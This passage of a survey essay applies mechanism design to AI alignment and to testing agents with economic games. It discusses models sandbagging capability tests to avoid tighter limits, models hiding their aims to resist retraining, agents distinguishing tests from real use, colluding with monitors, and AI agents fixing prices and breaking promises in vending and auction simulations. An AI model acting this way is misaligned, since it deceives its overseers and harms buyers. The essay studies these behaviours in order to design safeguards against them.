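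The theory also assumes that people know what they want and calculate how to get it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no settled preference and make one up on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that careless or unstable answers can matter as much as strategic ones, though it doesn't establish which majority was right. Incentives can encourage people to think harder, but an honest report of a preference they have just formed is still weak evidence of what they value. If few labellers are strategic, the drawbacks of a rule that guards against lying may also outweigh its benefits. The case for such rules is stronger where participants have a large stake in the result and enough influence to change it,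 as advertisers do.

Even when everyone reports honestly, a mechanism only carries out the goal its designer chose. Ana, Ben and Carl get behaviour X if the mechanism maximises total value, but Y if each of them gets one vote. Sun and colleagues note that their payments don't work for goals that aren't sums of values, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible. Procaccia (2026) argues that standard training from human feedback largely avoids the question of how to reconcile people's preferences, and proposes choosing models directly by their effects on people's welfare. Under that proposal, someone still has to decide how to weigh one person's welfare against another's.

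Sometimes annotators' own preferences aren't meant to count at all. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgment from those who provide evidence and those who have authority in their own right. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model tuned with human feedback, its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. For that purpose, a spot check against the researchers' judgment is the right test. But if annotators are meant to represent the public, the same check would remove the people whose disagreement the company most needs to hear.

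## Mechanisms for AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown

The annotators and advertisers in the previous section only had to report something, and the mechanism then produced the outcome. An AI agent also carries out the work, so it can describe itself truthfully and still ignore its instructions. Its designer may be unsure of both its aims and its abilities. Abilities are easier to deal with in one respect, because an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. For example, a model that can break into a computer network can fail a hacking test on purpose, but a model without the skill can't pass it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory on these features.

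### Honesty and obedience

In this theory, an agent's type consists of the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs about the situation, and the quality of the information it will receive before acting. The agent first makes a report. The mechanism then returns a plan, such as which fix to apply to each kind of software fault, and attaches a reward to every action, with minus infinity representing a ban. The agent then learns more about the situation and acts.

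A report can be anything that affects how the designer later treats the agent, such as a test score, an interview answer or a record of good behaviour on probation. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test, known as sandbagging, misreports its type. A model can also misreport its type without planning to. If developers retrain it whenever they detect misconduct, the misconduct that remains is the kind that appears only when the model is not being observed.

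The revelation principle from the previous section assumes that anyone can claim to be any type, and it can fail when some claims are impossible. Suppose model A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, but A can't pass for C. All three want access to a tool, and the designer wants only B and C to have it. If the designer accepts models that report B, A gets in by posing as B. If the designer accepts only models that report C, B gets in by posing as C and A stays out, but this works only because B lies. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best mechanism is NP-hard when the principle fails, even with two outcomes and types that all want the same thing.

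Bergemann and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that if one type can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, then the first can also pass for the third. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont introduced a condition of this kind in 1986. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) applies it to evidence that people can hide but not fabricate, such as test results.

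With this assumption, a designer can again search only among mechanisms in which agents report honestly, but each agent must also find it best to follow the plan. The designer has to check both requirements together, because an agent may gain by lying and disobeying even if it would lose by doing either alone. Suppose an agent gets a payoff of 5 by being honest and obedient. If it reports its full abilities and then misuses them, close monitoring catches it and it gets 2. If it poses as a weaker model and behaves like one, it gets 4. But if it poses as a weaker model and then uses its hidden abilities while nobody is watching, it gets 8.

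### A cap on what the agent may do

Suppose a company lets an agent decide how much to spend on a job. The right amount, in thousands of dollars, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent will see the right amount, but it aims to spend 0.2 more. The company's loss is the square of the gap between the amount spent and the right amount. If the agent chooses freely, it always overspends by 0.2, so the loss is 0.04.

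The best cap is 0.8. The agent then overshoots by 0.2 whenever the right amount is below 0.6, and spends exactly 0.8 otherwise. In those capped cases, the right amount lies between 0.6 and 1, so 0.8 is the best single guess. The expected loss is

0.6 × 0.2² + (0.2³ + 0.2³)/3 ≈ 0.029

For a known bias b of up to one half, the best cap is 1 − b and the loss is b² − 4b³/3. At a bias of one half, the agent would always choose the cap, so the company would do equally well by fixing the amount itself.

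| Company's policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Always spend 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Let the agent choose freely | 0.040 |
| Cap spending at 0.8 | 0.029 |
| No cap, but deduct 0.4 from the agent's reward for each unit spent | 0 |

The deduction in the last row exactly cancels the agent's bias toward overspending. To use it, the company must know the bias and have a reward that the agent weighs predictably against its other aims. A cap needs only software that blocks payments above it.

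### When a better score brings a tighter limit

Now suppose the company is equally likely to receive a weak model or a strong one, and can test the model before setting its cap. The strong model can pass for the weak one, but not vice versa.

If the weak model has a bias of 0.3 and the strong one a bias of 0.1, the best caps are 0.7 and 0.9. The strong model has no reason to underperform, since a low score would tighten its cap. The weak model would benefit from the looser cap but can't pass the harder test. The company's expected loss is about 0.031, the same as if it could see each model's type directly.

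If the biases are reversed, the company would like to cap the weak model at 0.9 and the strong one at 0.7. The strong model would then fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap, and the expected loss would be 0.036. Ignoring the test and capping both models at about 0.78 reduces the expected loss to 0.033. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, for a continuous range of abilities, no schedule of caps based on test scores beats a single cap for all models when bias rises with ability. When bias rises and then falls, the best schedule gives models in the middle range the same cap and gives a looser one to those that prove they are very capable.

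AI companies' safety policies often require stricter safeguards once tests reveal a dangerous ability. In this model, such a policy gives a capable, misaligned agent a reason to hide the ability. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models underperformed after learning that a high score would trigger restrictions. Testing can still be useful in practice, because the result assumes that a capable agent can hide its ability perfectly and that ability alone determines bias. Developers have tried to expose hidden abilities by adding small amounts of noise to an AI model, which would make some false reports impossible.

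Another approach is to make tests look like real work. *Friend or Foe* (2025) describes a 2024 model by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen in which the agent can't tell whether a task is a test and doesn't fully remember earlier ones. With enough tests, a misaligned agent either slips up and reveals itself or behaves well to avoid detection. Current AI systems may not fit the first assumption, since research that Bergemann and colleagues cite found that leading systems could distinguish tests from real use well above chance. *Friend or Foe* studies how to limit the damage by controlling the AI's information and discretion, without trying to detect misalignment.

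### Lower bias or less uncertainty

Training may leave developers unsure of a model's bias, and tests of ability don't help if every model can do everything. Any model can then claim any bias. Bergemann and colleagues show that, as long as the possible biases are not too large, a single cap is at least as good as any menu of permissions:

best cap = 1 − √(average bias² + variance of bias)

They call a smaller variance in the bias "interpretability". Reducing the variance raises the cap by as much as an equal reduction in the squared average bias. A model with a known bias of 0.2 gets a cap of 0.8, and so does a model whose bias is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.28, because its lower average of 0.16 offsets the uncertainty.

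However, each of the two is more valuable when combined with the other. The table compares a model whose bias is exactly the average with one whose bias is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below the average.

| Average bias | Loss with uncertain bias | Loss with bias at the average | Gain from certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0332 | 0.0293 | 0.0039 |
| 0.1 | 0.0154 | 0.0087 | 0.0068 |

Certainty is worth more for the better-aligned model because the company gives that model more freedom, which makes an unexpectedly high bias more costly.

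When the average bias is above one third, reducing the variance of the bias can make the company worse off. A wide spread includes some nearly aligned models, which choose well when given discretion, while the cap limits the damage from the others. This result compares a training method that produces varied models with one that always produces the average. Interpretability research, by contrast, usually aims to find out what one particular model is like, and that can't hurt a company that is free to ignore the answer. If the company could learn whether the bias was 0.04 or 0.28, it would set the cap at 0.96 or 0.72 respectively and reduce its expected loss from 0.027 to 0.025.

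### Rewards that depend on another agent

A second agent can make up for what the company designing the mechanism doesn't know. Suppose two agents each set the spending on separate but identical jobs. One wants to overspend and the other wants to underspend by the same amount, but the company doesn't know the size of this bias. It deducts 4.5 times the squared difference between their choices from each agent's reward. At the only Nash equilibrium, each agent misses the right spending level by a tenth of its bias. With biases of 0.2 and −0.2, the combined loss, measured as the sum of squared errors, falls from 0.08 to 0.0008. A multiplier larger than 4.5 would bring the loss closer to zero.

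Bergemann and colleagues prove this for any known relation in which one agent's bias falls continuously as the other's rises and both reach zero together. The size of the disagreement then reveals both biases, and a suitable reward cancels them. Without such a relation, the method can fail completely. For example, if both agents want to overspend by 0.2, they already agree, so the deduction never applies. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to design rewards when the biases can take any combination of values.

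A designer can in theory support any behaviour the agents are capable of by scoring each agent on how well its report predicts the others' reports. The designer has to know what each type of agent believes about the others, and to offer rewards large enough to outweigh any gain from lying. In another construction, a weaker, biased monitor chooses a stronger agent's reward from a menu designed so that the monitor's best choice is the one the designer wants.

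### Judging a debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) asks how the judge should pick the winner when each debater only wants to win. In its example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually raised or lowered productivity. Two economists with opposing views can each submit four historical cases, which the politician checks. One economist has 32 true cases to choose from and the other has 8. Both can therefore submit four true cases, and checking them doesn't show the politician which side has more.

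The politician can measure how much choice each side has by adding an arbitrary requirement. Suppose the politician announces a random ranking of all possible submissions and says the highest-ranked one wins. If each economist submitted only one case, the side with 8 of the 40 cases would win 20% of the time. With four cases each, the stronger side can make 35,960 different submissions and the weaker side only 70, so the weaker side wins 0.2% of the time.

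If the economists know each other's cases, the judge can do even better. The judge marks a small random share of submissions, prefers marked ones to unmarked ones, and tosses a coin in advance to decide which side wins for each pair of marked submissions. With the share that Heckett and Conitzer choose, the stronger side has about 160 marked submissions and the weaker side usually has none. The chance of a wrong decision is below 0.004%.

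With these rules, the judge benefits from the failure of the revelation principle. The debaters never report everything they know, and the judge learns from what they are able to submit. Finding the best rule is hard, and even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete. The judge also has to assume that the correct side has many more valid arguments. If there are many true but misleading examples, these rules will favour whichever side can find more of them.

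### Paying one model to audit another

In Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, the mechanism has to motivate an auditor as well as the model doing the work. The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 modelled crime as a choice that weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. One model, the solver, answers a question. Another, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for a costly but accurate check. If misbehaving is tempting but the penalty is large enough to outweigh the temptation under a certain audit, the only equilibrium is a random one:

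chance of good behaviour = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

chance of an audit = solver's gain from misbehaving / penalty for getting caught

Suppose a catch earns the auditor 10, an audit costs 1 and a false alarm costs another 2. The solver gains 1 by misbehaving and loses 4 if caught. In equilibrium, the solver behaves well 75% of the time and the auditor checks 25% of its answers. Doubling the solver's penalty doesn't improve its behaviour, because the auditor checks half as often, which leaves misbehaviour just as tempting as before. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 22 increases good behaviour to 87.5%.

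Models that learn gradually may never settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training. In their experiment, a solver, which was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, either wrote a program or declined, and an auditor tried to write a test the program would fail. After each stage of training, a controller picked one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently worked well. The share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed near 60% with fixed rewards.

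On a separate benchmark, the share of wrong programs was 57%, compared with 84% under a fixed reward for correct answers, and the solver also declined far more often. It solved fewer problems overall than the fixed-reward version and did worse than the starting model by the researchers' own scoring of outcomes. Each method had only one training run. Training further with the final rewards held fixed would test more directly whether the good behaviour depends on the controller's adjustments.

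This approach suits programs because running them shows whether they work. A common objection is that rewards can't govern behaviour that nobody can check, such as whether an adviser gives an honest view of the next decade. The framework of Bergemann and colleagues has the same limit, since a designer who can measure neither the agent's action nor the situation can't influence behaviour through rewards. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a debate could supply the verdict when no test exists, but that verdict would be less reliable. Where no verdict is possible, good behaviour depends on how the model generalises from the cases that people could check. Incentives during training may influence how it generalises, but the equilibrium calculation doesn't predict this.

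The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, lists a related open problem in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. A designer may fail to foresee some of the agent's possible actions. In 2015, the economist Gabriel Carroll proved that an employer who doesn't know a worker's options can do best by paying a fixed share of the results. The proof assumes that the worker has no option, such as sabotage, that would severely harm the employer, but people worry about AI agents taking exactly such actions. UK AISI also asks how to stop an agent from colluding with its monitor. AI systems might show each other parts of their code or reasoning, which could make their promises more credible than promises between people.

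### Preferences that may not stay the same

Like economists since Samuelson, Bergemann and colleagues are willing to treat preferences as a summary of consistent choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives this approach some support: rankings fitted separately to seven models' choices predicted about 94% of further choices. But as its title indicates, such preferences may not work as incentives. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's measured preferences also change with its deployment context.

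Bergemann and colleagues suggest treating their results as conditional on the prompt. This seriously limits their use for screening, because a test and a real job come with different prompts. If those prompts bring out different preferences, even an honest report during the test reveals little about how the agent will act on the job.

Developers can also change an AI model's preferences in response to its behaviour, whereas most economic models take preferences as given. UK AISI points out that an AI model that knows it is in training may want to avoid such changes. It would then have a reason to hide its aims even if it didn't care about the rewards on offer.

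### Whether the designer can commit

All these mechanisms require the designer to stick to the announced rules. When stronger models are less biased, this is easy, because the company still wants the cap it promised after seeing an honest test result. When stronger models are more biased, the company might promise to ignore the score and cap every model at 0.78. But once a strong model had performed honestly, the company would want to tighten its cap to 0.7. A model that expected this would deliberately fail the test, so the company would have to bind itself in advance or not run the test.

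Some instruments work without the agent's trust. Software can enforce a cap, and training rewards change a model's weights whether or not the model believes in them. But a promise of future treatment depends on the agent's trust. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* observes that people routinely lie to models during safety tests and that developers control much of what models see, so a model would have good reason to doubt a real offer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that developers would have to offer a misaligned AI better terms to make up for this doubt.

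The problem grows when the designer and the agent interact repeatedly. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the theory to agents whose reports and actions affect their future permissions. The designer can then reward honesty with more freedom later, but the agent also has to consider how the designer will use what it reveals. Tian assumes that the designer commits at the start to a rule for every possible history, so an AI company would have to commit before it knew what its later models could do.

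## Turning an economic game into a test scenario

Before a company sets an agent's permissions or rewards, it needs some idea of how the agent behaves when interests conflict. One way to find out is to have the agent play a small game with such a conflict. Because the tester sets the payoffs, they can compare the agent's choices with what theory predicts, or with what people did in the same position.

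### From a concern to a game

Chen and colleagues match common policy concerns with games that experimental economists have used for decades. Some of their pairings are below.

| Concern | Game | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Repeated price setting | Drift towards competitive or monopoly prices |
| Honesty with entrusted money | Trust game: one player hands over money, which grows, and the other returns some or keeps it all | Whether the agent still returns money when keeping it pays more |
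| Fair division | Ultimatum game: one player proposes a split, and both get little or nothing if the other refuses | Response to inequality and to the risk of refusal |
| Cooperation | Public goods game: players pay into a pot that grows and is shared equally | Free riding, and whether choices fit beliefs about others |
| Shared resources | Common-pool game: players draw on a stock that can run out | Overuse, and the response to depletion |

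A full scenario takes a few more decisions:

1. Name the concern, including who could be harmed.
2. Pick a game in which the same kind of choice causes that harm.
3. Decide which roles people play and which AI agents play.
4. Set the payoffs so that the harmful choice is tempting.
5. Fix what each player sees, and when.
6. Choose a benchmark, such as the one-shot Nash equilibrium, the best joint outcome or the choices of people in the same role.
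7. Vary the payoffs, the stakes and the wording, one at a time.

### Two shopping agents and a buyer

Suppose we are concerned that shopping agents will overcharge their users. Rosa wants a used bicycle and would pay up to $100. Two AI agents from rival companies can each get one for $60 and keep whatever she pays above that. Each sends her a single quote in whole dollars without seeing the other's. She accepts the lower quote, or tosses a coin if they are equal.

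This is Bertrand's game with one customer, so each agent gains by undercutting a high quote. Once both quote $62, undercutting no longer raises an agent's expected profit, because each expects $1 and would also earn $1 by dropping to $61. The game is in equilibrium when both agents quote the same price of $60, $61 or $62, so a price of $85 would need another explanation.

Changing one rule at a time changes the benchmark:

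| Change to the scenario | Predicted price |
|---|---|
| None | $60 to $62 |
| One agent has to pay $80 for its bicycle | About $80 |
| Rosa wants two bicycles and each agent has only one | $100 each |
| The second agent sees the first one's quote | $61 or $62 |
| Both agents promise to match any lower quote | $100 |
| Rosa names a price, and the agents accept or refuse | $60 or $61 |
| Rosa buys every week, with no known last week | Anything from $60 to $100 |

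When Rosa wants two bicycles, neither agent can take the other's sale, so neither has a reason to quote less than $100. A tester who kept the old benchmark would accuse the agents of collusion when each was only responding to a shortage.

The order of the two quotes hardly matters here, because the first agent expects the second to undercut any high price. Promises to match a lower quote matter much more. If one agent cuts its price from $100 to $99, the other matches it, and the first agent's expected profit falls from $20 to $19.50. Rosa does best by moving first herself, as a Stackelberg leader. She could then get the bicycle for about $61 even from a single agent, if she knows its cost and it believes she would walk away.

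In both the weekly version and the running market, a discount factor of about one half is enough for the threat of a price war to keep the price at $100.

### Estimating an agent's preferences

A single choice rarely reveals why an agent made it, so testers collect choices under many payoffs and fit a formula to them. Lu, Dhanda, Chen and Hansen did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025, revised in 2026). The model played 50 sessions of three games, each with six sets of payoffs: a trust game, an ultimatum game, and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The human benchmark came from 112 people in an earlier experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger.

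The formula starts with the player's own payoff. It subtracts an "envy" weight times the amount by which the other player is ahead, and a "guilt" weight times the amount by which the player is ahead. A third, "Kantian" weight measures how much the player cares about what it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy.

| Weight | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Envy | 0.04 | 0.16 |
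| Guilt | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Kantian | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, the first player has cooperated. The second can cooperate, which gives both players 65 points, or defect, which gives the second player 90 and the first 10. Counting only guilt, defecting is worth 90 − 0.61 × 80 = 41 to GPT-4o and 90 − 0.24 × 80 = 71 to a typical person. The formula therefore predicts that GPT-4o will cooperate and the person will defect. GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time and people 31%.

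The weights are less informative about how GPT-4o would respond to new payoffs. Across the six prisoner's dilemmas, between 15% and 50% of people returned cooperation, depending on the game, while GPT-4o did so 90% to 100% of the time. Lu and colleagues treat the estimates as a summary of behaviour and make no claim about the model's motives.

The numbers also differ between accounts of the same work. Chen and colleagues give GPT-4o a guilt weight of 0.67 and an envy weight of 0.18, which would make its envy about as strong as people's instead of much weaker. They add that other frontier models behaved similarly. But in the 2026 version of the paper, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini cooperated in at most 2% of their choices in the prisoner's dilemmas, so a profile of one model is a poor guide to another, even from the same company.

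### Training on synthetic choices

The same formula can produce training data. Lu and colleagues generated 400 prisoner's dilemmas for each of two agent types and calculated that type's best strategy in each game. One type maximizes only its own payoff. The other, which they call moral, gives equal weight to its own expected payoff and to what it would earn if both players used its strategy. They then trained GPT-4o on the games, the calculations and the answers.

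In one example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. The calculation assumes that 28% of people cooperate after the first player cooperates and 11% cooperate after the first player defects. A self-interested first player therefore expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting. The model answer is to cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second.

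The self-interested agent applied this answer too broadly. It cooperated as first mover in every prisoner's dilemma in the test, including one where, by its own stated beliefs, cooperating was worth 27.5 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many games in which cooperating first was right.

The gap between the theory and the trained agents is larger in the ultimatum game. Under either formula, a responder offered 15 points out of 100 should accept, because refusing would yield only 10. People accepted 81% of the time and untrained GPT-4o 54% of the time. After training on a different game, the self-interested agent never accepted and the moral agent accepted only 2% of the time.

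Results outside the games were more encouraging. On StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to prompts that try to trick a model into harmful answers, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.84. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the moral agent. They also report that accuracy on a social bias test rose from 0.72 to 0.97 for questions with enough information to answer. Accuracy on short factual questions barely changed. These gains are surprisingly large for training on 400 arithmetic examples. Training GPT-4o on equally careful reasoning with no moral content would help show whether the preferences caused the gains.

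Lu and colleagues also tested the agents in the logit market (competitive price 1.47, monopoly price 1.93), with prompts adapted from the two that Fish and colleagues used. For each prompt, each agent played against a copy of itself in three runs of 300 rounds. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds.

| Agent | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the training | 1.84 | 1.53 |
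| Self-interested | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Moral training lowered prices by 0.20 under one prompt and 0.09 under the other. Switching the prompt changed prices by at least as much, between 0.20 and 0.31 depending on the agent. With the profit prompt, the self-interested agents' average price ended a little over halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and the moral agents' about a third of the way. These averages are more moderate than the description by Chen and colleagues, who write that the self-interested agents settle at monopoly pricing and the moral ones resist stable collusion.

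### How far game training carries over

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained language models in games with explicit moral rewards. Lu and colleagues built on this work. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that Tennant and colleagues' test games were too similar to the training games to show that the models had learned anything general.

*Pedagogical Games* (ICML 2026) uses a harder test. It fine-tunes a model only on numerical games, without moral language, and then places it in interactive environments unrelated to those games. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only after training on repeated public goods games whose complexity suited the model's ability. Training on reciprocity between pairs of players did not carry over to these environments.

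In a public goods game, four players might each decide whether to put a dollar into a pot that the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each dollar returns only 50 cents to its giver but $2 to the group. The result may arise because such a game makes an agent consider everyone its choice affects, while an agent can play a two-player game well by copying its partner. The result seems to conflict with the benchmark gains of Lu and colleagues, who trained on a two-player game. However, their model learned from worked answers instead of rewards, and refusing a harmful request is a different task from acting well over many steps.

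Cooperative training can also make an agent easier to exploit, a risk that *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes in earlier work. In the logit market with the profit prompt, a moral agent paired with a self-interested one charged 1.68, while its rival charged 1.66 and earned more. Cooperation may sometimes spread to the other agents instead. In *Alignment Propagation*, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues propose training one cooperative "seed" agent to influence untrained agents, and study this in a group dilemma and a simulated world where agents compete for resources. A useful test should therefore pair a trained agent with selfish partners as well as copies of itself.

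### Certifying agents before use

Chen and colleagues propose basing a certificate on such tests. An accredited evaluator would get controlled access to a model, choose games that match its intended use and estimate its preferences. The evaluator would then check whether the estimates predict its behaviour in markets and other simulations that the model had not seen. The developer could change the model's training between these steps and would not have to publish its code or weights.

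A certificate would cover one combination of model version, system prompt, tools, field of use and decision rights, and changing any of these would require a new test. If a certified model later caused harm, a court would presume the developer had not been negligent unless the claimant showed otherwise. A stricter version would require insurance for high-impact systems, which would give insurers a reason to demand certificates.

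The narrow scope is sensible, and given the results of Bichler and colleagues, a certificate for a pricing agent should also specify how the software presents past sales. This would be inconvenient, since a shop owner could void the certificate by editing one sentence of the prompt. The larger difficulty is that preferences learned in one simple game may not predict choices in another, as the trained agents' refusals in the ultimatum game show, and a real market differs far more from the first game. Legal protection would be premature until profiles reliably predict choices in new settings.

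### Auctions, vending machines and marketplaces

Richer simulations add features that a small game leaves out, such as conversation. In a double auction, several buyers and several sellers make offers at the same time. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* found that sellers colluded more when they could message each other directly. The choice of model, oversight, and urgent messages from authority figures also affected how much they colluded.

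*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes an eight-round auction with three buyers and three sellers, all language models. The prompts told each agent to maximise profit and offered a message channel without suggesting any use for it. OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and scored anti-competitive conduct out of 10. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, both 2025 models.

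Many of the quoted messages are plain attempts to fix prices, but the scores measure conduct, not how much buyers lost. The judge was also one of the models under test. The prompt told agents that they were only execution algorithms and that another system handled risk checks, which may have discouraged them from considering the law. Removing that sentence would be a simple variation to test.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark from Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, managing stock, prices and suppliers. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena version.

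In a later run, GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and all three paid $1.50 for a drink. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. If buyers always chose the cheapest machine, Sol would have gone from earning 65 cents a drink on a third of sales to earning 64 cents a drink on nearly all of them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5, not Sol, finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

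Sol's move shows why the procedure has to start with the concern, since a single profit score would measure neither honesty nor competition. A test of honesty would count the broken promise against Sol, while a test of competition would count the proposed price floor against it and the price cut in its favour, although a one-cent cut hardly helps buyers.

In Microsoft's simulation *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), assistant agents shop for consumers and service agents sell for businesses. The best models came close to the highest possible welfare, but only when search worked ideally, and results fell sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality. If Rosa's assistant behaved this way, the faster shopping agent could ask for $100 and competition would no longer protect her.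 Microsoft argues on its *Magentic Marketplace* page that studying agents alone or in pairs misses such effects. Small games are still useful afterwards for finding out which feature of the large market caused a result.

### Threats to validity

An agent may recognise a famous game and recite the expected answer. Chen and colleagues worry that a developer could add software that detects such games and plays them fairly. They suggest drawing payoffs, wording and settings from a very large pool, keeping the draws secret until the test, and checking for "fair" play that ignores payoffs. They would treat deliberate test detection as the law treats devices that cheat emissions tests. Another safeguard is to use near-identical games with different answers. An agent that had only memorised Bertrand's result would quote Rosa about $60 whether she wanted one bicycle or two.

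Realistic detail alone doesn't solve this problem. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that models in the Arena knew they were in a simulation and deceived each other anyway. They might or might not behave better in a real shop, so testers should compare simulated behaviour with records from limited real use.

Wording can affect a model's choices far more than payoffs do. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the prisoner's dilemma with either the original instructions for human participants or a machine-refined version. After the other player had defected, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time with the original wording and 2% of the time with the refined wording. Raising the stated value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000 increased the latter figure only to 4%. Chen and colleagues describe the findings as robust to stakes and wording, but these numbers support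 only robustness to stakes. The main comparison with people also uses the refined version, which the people never read. Testers should write several equivalent versions of the instructions before seeing any results, report the full range of results, and draw conclusions about a model's preferences only where payoffs change its behaviour more than wording does.

When a game has many equilibria, almost any result can seem to confirm the theory. In Rosa's weekly purchases, prices of $65 and $95 are both consistent with patient, self-interested agents. A tester can start runs from different prices, add a version with a known last week, and force one agent to cut its price to see whether the other retaliates. The one-shot price can still be used to measure what buyers lose, even when it doesn't predict what agents will do.

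Simulated people are cheaper than real ones but often behave differently. When asked whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, GPT-4o called this the moral choice in all 200 sessions, while 21% to 26% of people disagreed. Lu and colleagues also cite work by Yuan Gao and others on a game in which players request between 11 and 20 units of money and earn a bonus if they request exactly one unit less than their opponent. Language models played very differently from people, and neither elaborate prompts nor light fine-tuning produced humanlike play that carried over to new settings.

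A simulated Rosa might accept any quote up to $100, while a real buyer might refuse $95 out of annoyance or take the first offer to save time. Simulated buyers are good enough for finding software faults and narrowing down the variations. For any claim about harm to people, real participants should play Rosa's part, with real money and the same screen customers would see.
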